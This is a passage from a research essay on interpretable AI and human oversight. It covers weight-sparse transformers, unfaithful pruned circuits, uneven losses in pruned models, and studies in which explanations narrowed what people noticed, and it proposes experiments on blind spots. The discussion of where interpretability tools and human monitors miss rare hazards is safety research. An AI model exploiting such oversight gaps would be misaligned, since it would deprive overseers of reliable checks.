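where M is the relative width of certain layers and K is the number of neurons in each of those layers that may be active at once. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. In their main model, only 8 of 8,192 neurons per layer are active on any token. A language model wrote descriptions of individual neurons and used them to predict when each neuron would be active. It was right 86.6% of the time for this model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would give 50%.

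Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because modern chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. They don't expect such models to reach the capabilities of the best dense ones. Scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable was also difficult, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge a year later.

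### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They started with a trained dense model and trained a sparse model with bridges to it before each attention step and each block of neurons. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. Training rewards accurate translations. It also rewards mixtures of the two models, which switch from one to the other partway through, for making the same predictions as the dense model.

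In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect.

The team suggests building bridged models for narrow but important subjects such as deception, which would avoid having to explain everything a large model does. The bridges' omissions would then matter. Each bridge works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so it may not carry over a danger that the dense model represents but the sparse model lacks the capacity to represent. The two published tests concern common features of code and don't measure whether this happens.

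### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit explains only the task that someone chose to study. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead studied what single weights do across all kinds of text. They set a weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing where the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half of the text.

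On fresh text, 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' code models reliably passed. One weight, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from". In a sparse model trained on simple stories, 9.6% reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

This is good evidence that sparsity makes weights easier to describe, but the test would often miss a rare hazard. If a weight changes the loss by 1 on one token in a million, its average effect is 0.000001, which is roughly where the researchers can no longer distinguish an effect from numerical noise. A rule can also pass while leaving a quarter of the effect unexplained, and that quarter could include a second, rare function. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and that they haven't tested the rules on unfamiliar kinds of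 text.

### Circuits that misrepresent the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on English stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the pruning method could also find circuits for behaviour the model doesn't have. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the next word should be "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this task with over 95% accuracy. The corresponding real task, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes.

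Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori pruned the model using only sentences that named one man and one woman. A circuit could succeed on these by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero.

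These circuits misrepresented the model because the examples used to find them left out a type of sentence. A circuit extracted from common cases could omit whatever the model does in a rare and dangerous one, even if it accounts for every case tested. Drori's version of the method set inactive nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. As Drori notes, the results show a flaw in the pruning method and don't count against sparse training itself.

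### What pruned image classifiers lost

Research on pruning models to make them smaller suggests what a sparse model might lose. In experiments on ImageNet, Hooker and colleagues found that pruning hurt accuracy on some classes more than others. They also asked 85 people to examine 1,230 photographs, including some on which pruned and unpruned networks typically disagreed. About 44% of those photographs required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Those photographs were also more likely to show several objects (59% against 40%).

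The team concluded that pruning does more uneven damage than quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. However, they compared heavily pruned networks with quantized ones that had lost much less accuracy. Putting all the networks in order of accuracy gives a different picture:

| Network | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – |
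| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |

The number of affected classes rises as accuracy falls, whichever method caused the fall. At 76.46% accuracy, the pruned network has fewer affected classes than the quantized one. Much of the unevenness may therefore come from the overall loss of accuracy. If so, a sparse model that matches a dense one's average accuracy might show little of it.

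Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, looked at under-represented groups. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The paper emphasises that false positives rose by 49.54% for men and by only 6.32% for women, but these are relative changes. The published figures imply the following rates:

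| | Original | 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Men wrongly labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| Women wrongly labelled blond | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% |

The false positives are men who aren't blond. This group is large, so the rarity of blond men is at most an indirect explanation. The clearest measure of a blind spot is how many blond men the network misses. Pruning lowered recall by about 5 percentage points for blond men and nearly 8 for blond women, but the relative drop was larger for men (14% against 10%). The original network already missed most blond men, so pruning worsened an existing blind spot.

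### Pruned language models

In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2019 design with text classifiers, training 9,840 networks across two architectures, four datasets and eight pruning methods. Accuracy fell much further on texts where pruned and unpruned networks typically disagreed than on the whole test set. The comparison itself produces part of this gap, because accuracy can change only where the networks disagree. The affected texts were longer and harder to read, but they came from rare and common classes alike.

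Pruned language models can lose facts while remaining fluent. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that pruning only 25% to 30% of the weights caused large losses on knowledge questions in the LLM-KICK benchmark, although perplexity, a standard measure of average prediction error, barely rose. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that factual recall disappears more abruptly than language-modelling quality. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing attention heads that a language task didn't need greatly reduced how much training text models could recite, while their scores on that task stayed about the same or improved.

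None of these results shows that models lose rare facts first. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) tested this directly and found no systematic tendency. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, models usually lost a larger fraction of their accuracy on the well-known ones, though they still answered more of those correctly. A second dataset showed the same pattern more weakly. One possible reason is that a model's few correct answers about obscure subjects include lucky guesses, which pruning won't necessarily remove.

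Results for groups of people are also mixed. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) studied speech recognition and found that relative gaps between accents stayed about the same in one English and one Dutch speech collection. Overall errors began rising in the first round of pruning, so a developer would have noticed the damage.

### Pruning for size and sparsity for legibility

These findings may not apply to weight-sparse transformers. A common objection is that pruning removes weights from a finished model, whereas a sparse model learns under the constraint. This applies less to the image studies, because Hooker and colleagues removed weights gradually during training, much as Gao and colleagues do. It applies more to studies that prune a trained language model without training it further.

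Hooker and colleagues compared a network with a pruned version of itself, which had less capacity. Gao and colleagues instead made the sparse model wider and compared it with a dense model that predicts equally well. The extra width might let the sparse model keep rare knowledge that a pruned network would lose.

Pruning a model to make it smaller can even make it harder to interpret. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) found in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that pruning can make an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) less reliable.

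Sparse training might remove weights that don't help the model. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, discusses interference weights, which connect unrelated features that have to share a limited number of activations. These weights are either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. If most of the missing weights are interference weights, a sparse model might lose nothing of value.

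The training procedure may make it harder for a model to learn rare patterns. Once the procedure sets a weight to zero, the weight can return only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight. The optimiser carries forward the direction of earlier updates for about ten steps. A connection for a common pattern therefore benefits from similar updates at almost every step, while one for a rare hazard gets an occasional update that may be erased when the procedure next zeroes the smallest weights. A rare connection could still survive if the model learns it early, before the limit on nonzero weights tightens, because the procedure removes weights based on their size, not how often they are useful.

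Limiting activations could have a similar effect. To avoid wasting neurons, Korznikov and colleagues reset any neuron that is active on fewer than one token in 200,000. They would therefore reset a neuron that responded only to a hazard rarer than that.

### A comparison on rare knowledge

Nobody appears to have published a test of rare knowledge or rare hazards in weight-sparse transformers. The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who compared the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens. Both kinds of model had high losses on largely the same tokens, and their losses were about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models with different random starts. This makes a widespread difference unlikely, but rare tokens have little influence on the correlation.

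A direct test could add invented facts to the training data, such as that a made-up function deletes a user's files unless the programmer sets a certain option. Researchers could then control how often the models see each fact. They could create 400 facts for each of four frequencies (10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 appearances). Each appearance should include both the function and the option, since *LMEnt* (2025) found that a model's recall depends more closely on how often a subject and its answer occur together than on the subject's popularity.

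The researchers would then train three kinds of model on the same data, each from several random starts:

- a weight-sparse model
- a dense model with the same average loss
- a larger model, pruned gradually during training until it has the same average loss

The third would show whether the findings on compression carry over. Matching the average loss wouldn't hide a difference on rare facts, because those facts barely affect the average. Gao and colleagues trained on up to about 35 billion tokens, and the 400 facts that appear 100 times each would affect only about 40,000 of them.

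The test should record whether each model writes the required option unprompted, whether it can pick the option from a list, and how highly it ranks the option, because these results can differ. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a pruned model asked when the Azores were discovered answered "the 15th century" instead of "Around 1427", but it chose the right date from a list, and the first token of the correct answer ranked third among its predictions. A sparse model that could pick the required option but didn't write it would still produce dangerous code. If the dense model wrote the option for 50% of the facts at some frequency and the sparse model for 40%, 400 facts would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

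The researchers should also extract a circuit for calling ordinary functions and check whether it predicts what the sparse model does with the dangerous ones. The result meets all three conditions for a blind spot if the dense model includes the option, the sparse model leaves it out, and the circuit gives no sign of the omission. If the sparse model includes the option but the circuit doesn't, only the explanation has failed.

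An easier first step could use the 35 models that Korznikov and colleagues released. These models limit activations instead of weights, but they were all trained on the same stories from the same random start, and they include a sparse and a dense model with the same loss. Researchers could count how often each word occurs in the stories and check whether the sparse model does worse than the dense one on the rarest words.

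## People who oversee legible models

When a model misses a danger, the person who checks its decisions may still notice it. The inspector who uses the building-site monitor also has the photograph and could spot the bulging trench wall. But a checklist may draw the inspector's attention to guardrails and helmets, so a legibility constraint could affect what the person misses as well as what the model misses. To test this, researchers can give two groups the same predictions and show the model's workings to only one of them, with the other group as the matched baseline.

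### Apartment prices with and without the workings

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) compared more and less legible models in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a linear regression model. For some, the model used two variables (bathrooms and floor area), and for others it used eight. Within each group, some participants saw the weight of every variable and others saw only the prediction. The two models gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, and every participant saw the values of all eight variables, so almost the only difference between the groups was how the model looked.

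The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments, each person saw twelve more. For each of these, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued the invented apartment at $700,000 more than the same space with one bathroom.

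On ordinary apartments, the presentation made little difference. In the 2021 version of the paper, the four groups with a model had average errors of $232,000 to $248,000, compared with $331,000 for people without one. Those who saw the two-variable formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, with an average error of $132,000, compared with at least $206,000 for the others. But they didn't follow the predictions any more closely than people with the opaque eight-variable model, although doing so would have made them more accurate.

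Seeing the model's workings made people correct less of its mistake on the three-bathroom apartment. People who saw the workings valued it at about $1.4 million on average, compared with about $1.3 million for people who didn't. On the two-bathroom apartment, both groups' estimates differed from the model's prediction by similar amounts, but those who saw the workings were further from the real selling price. The main results were the same when the team divided the prices by ten and tested 750 new people.

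This closely resembles a blind spot, because the groups did about equally well on ordinary cases and differed on a rare one. Three bathrooms was strange given the number of bedrooms, but the two-variable formula didn't include bedrooms, so the formula didn't show the problem.

### Information overload and a warning

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected that seeing the model's workings would help people notice its mistakes. Their main explanation for the opposite result is information overload, meaning the extra numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who understood the formula had correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate.

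In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve apartment prices before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. Seeing the model's workings no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. This result is consistent with both explanations, because participants had already studied each apartment without distraction, and the number they saw while revising was their own first estimate.

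The fourth experiment removed the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction. All 800 participants used the two-variable model, and half saw a message in red saying that the unusual apartments had a strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table gives the participants' average estimates for two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

| Size | Workings shown | Workings hidden | Shown, with warning | Hidden, with warning |
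|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the model's workings again corrected less of its mistake, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, the remaining difference was not statistically significant for either apartment, which supports the idea that people had overlooked the strange layout. But the warning also told people to take the layout into account, so some may have lowered their estimates only because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

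Warnings like this are harder to give in practice, because the researchers already knew which apartments were strange. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. It could flag three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, since both numbers are in the data. But if it used only the building-site checklist, it couldn't flag a bulging trench wall, which isn't on the list. Frequent warnings may also stop working. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), a paper on how people miss AI edits to images, cites evidence that people quickly get used to repeated warnings that look alike.

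The experiments tested members of the public on a short task, and the effect was moderate, at about $110,000 on an apartment valued at more than $1 million. Legibility also helped the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and noticing how much it added to the price for a bathroom. An auditor with time to study a model's workings can therefore find a flaw in them, even though seeing those workings makes the flaw harder to notice for someone handling one case after another.

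### Radiologists and the gorilla

Psychologists have studied a similar failure in people without AI help. Inattentional blindness, which inspired the ten-patch driving agent, became widely known through a 1999 experiment by Simons and Chabris. About half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts make the same mistake. They asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into several slices. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that 20 of the 24 (83%) missed it. No one in a comparison group without medical training noticed it. Eye tracking showed that some radiologists had looked directly at the gorilla without reporting it.

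Using a gorilla may exaggerate the problem, because a gorilla is not a medical finding. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists learn to look for incidental findings, which aren't the purpose of the scan but may matter to the patient. Experts have prepared for these peripheral hazards, but not for a gorilla. However, Shin cites a 2021 study by Williams and colleagues in which experts missed clinically relevant disease. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* also covers experiments with relevant findings, such as a large breast mass. It adds that radiologists who have found one abnormality can become less likely to notice another. Similarly, an inspector whose checklist already shows a missing guardrail might stop looking for other hazards.

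People can miss hazards even when they are looking for them. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes a study by Pammer and colleagues in which people saw photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive. Of those shown a child running towards the road, 10% didn't report the child. More than half missed an adult or a child standing close to the road.

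In Shin's summary, experiments by Most and colleagues in 2001 and 2005 found that what people notice depends mainly on what they have decided to look for. A checklist of named concepts could narrow an overseer's search in the same way.

This research shows that a person can look straight at something and not register it, so giving an overseer the original image doesn't guarantee a second check. But it doesn't show that a legible model causes such misses. The radiologists had no AI, and their instructions narrowed their search. The people estimating apartment prices had a model, but they were reading a few numbers, and the researchers didn't record where they looked or what they were thinking, so some may have noticed the three bathrooms and trusted the formula anyway. Neither study tested a concept layer or a sparse autoencoder.

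### Concept explanations and the model's mistakes

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested concept layers in two studies, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people tried to tell apart two species of sparrow. Each model used six concepts, such as time pressure in an email or a striped chest on a bird. One group worked without AI, and another saw only the model's answer. A third also saw which concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could change those concepts and see the answer update. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

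Seeing the model's concepts helped people catch its mistakes in classifying emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. On the other emails, the published averages imply that both groups were right about 87% of the time. Overseers most need help when the model is wrong, but the 13-point difference was barely significant and depends on six misclassified emails. People who could also change the concepts had no significant advantage on these emails, even though they saw the same information.

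For the birds, the concepts didn't clearly help people catch mistakes.

| Group | All birds | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Concepts that people could change | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The three approximate figures follow from the other columns, because everyone saw eight birds that the model got right and two that it got wrong. Rounding could move these figures by up to about 5 points. People seem to have done best on the model's mistakes when they had no AI, and seeing the concepts didn't seem to restore their independence. However, none of the differences in the last column was statistically significant, and the study used only four misclassified photographs.

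Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models help most when people find the task difficult and the concepts are easy to see. The bird task meets both conditions, and the results for overall accuracy fit this conclusion. But the only significant gain in catching mistakes came in the email task, which was familiar and had vaguer concepts. People may need some ability to judge the task themselves before an explanation can help them reject a wrong answer.

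People also left most wrongly detected concepts unchanged. They changed 22% of them in the emails and 33% in the birds, compared with 9% and 5% of the correctly detected ones. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. People who changed concepts in the birds were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the answer, but this may be because they were more motivated.

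An earlier study found similar limits among experts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with dermatology expertise to diagnose ten skin images each, with help from a model that was right about seven of the ten. The experts agreed with the model on 81.8% of images when they left the concepts alone, more often than its accuracy justified. They agreed with its original answer on 65.6% when they adjusted concepts. The team takes this as evidence that adjusting concepts helps people trust a model the right amount, but the experts may have adjusted them because they already doubted the answer. Their accuracy was almost the same with adjustments (78.6%) as without (78.0%).

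The experts' corrections usually made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's diagnosis. But when Koh and colleagues simulated corrections, the model's decisions usually improved. Furby and colleagues suggest that people and the model give weight to different concepts.

Their second study had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts described the cards. Seeing the concepts improved play, from 84.6% correct moves to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Each group had only 13 people, but the difference was significant when the groups were combined. The less accurate model had learned from aces and sevens in a different style, so it sometimes misread the cards. Players could catch these errors by comparing the listed concepts with the cards.

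### Highlighted regions

Some medical systems mark parts of an image instead of listing concepts. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* tested a model that draws boxes around possible lesions in pictures from a swallowed camera. Readers missed 18 of 1,550 lesions with the boxes and 211 without them. The improvement held for all eight types of lesion, including the less common ones.

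Every lesion that readers recorded with the model's help was inside a box the model had drawn. Readers may have stopped searching elsewhere, or the model may have marked nearly every lesion. Either way, readers missed far fewer lesions overall with its help. But if they did stop searching outside the boxes, they could miss a rare kind of lesion that the model never marks.

Eye tracking could help distinguish these explanations. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* measured how a detection program's marks affected the time radiologists spent looking at lesions and how much of the lungs their gaze covered. If marks reduce the area people examine, people could be more likely to miss unmarked hazards even while total detections rise.

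### A test with a hazard missing from the list

None of these experiments isolates mistakes caused by something the concept explanation leaves out. Some of the items misclassified in Bogani and colleagues' study could have had a wrong concept listed, which a careful reader could notice, and for others the six concepts could have been too few to decide the answer. A direct test would use site photographs that show a bulging trench wall, but for which every checklist entry is correct and the monitor raises no alarm. One group would inspect the photographs without AI, a second would also see that there was no alarm, and a third would see the completed checklist too. If the third group missed more of the bulging walls than the second, the checklist would have narrowed people's attention.

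If each person judged one such photograph, about 220 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the email study (68% against 55%). The researchers should mix these photographs with many ordinary ones, so that people don't start looking for trenches. They should also track where people look, because someone who never looks at the trench needs a reason to examine the rest of the picture, while someone who looks at it but misses the danger may need to be told what a failing wall looks like. A fourth group could use a checklist with the added line "trench walls: not assessed", to test whether disclosing the gap is enough to make people check.
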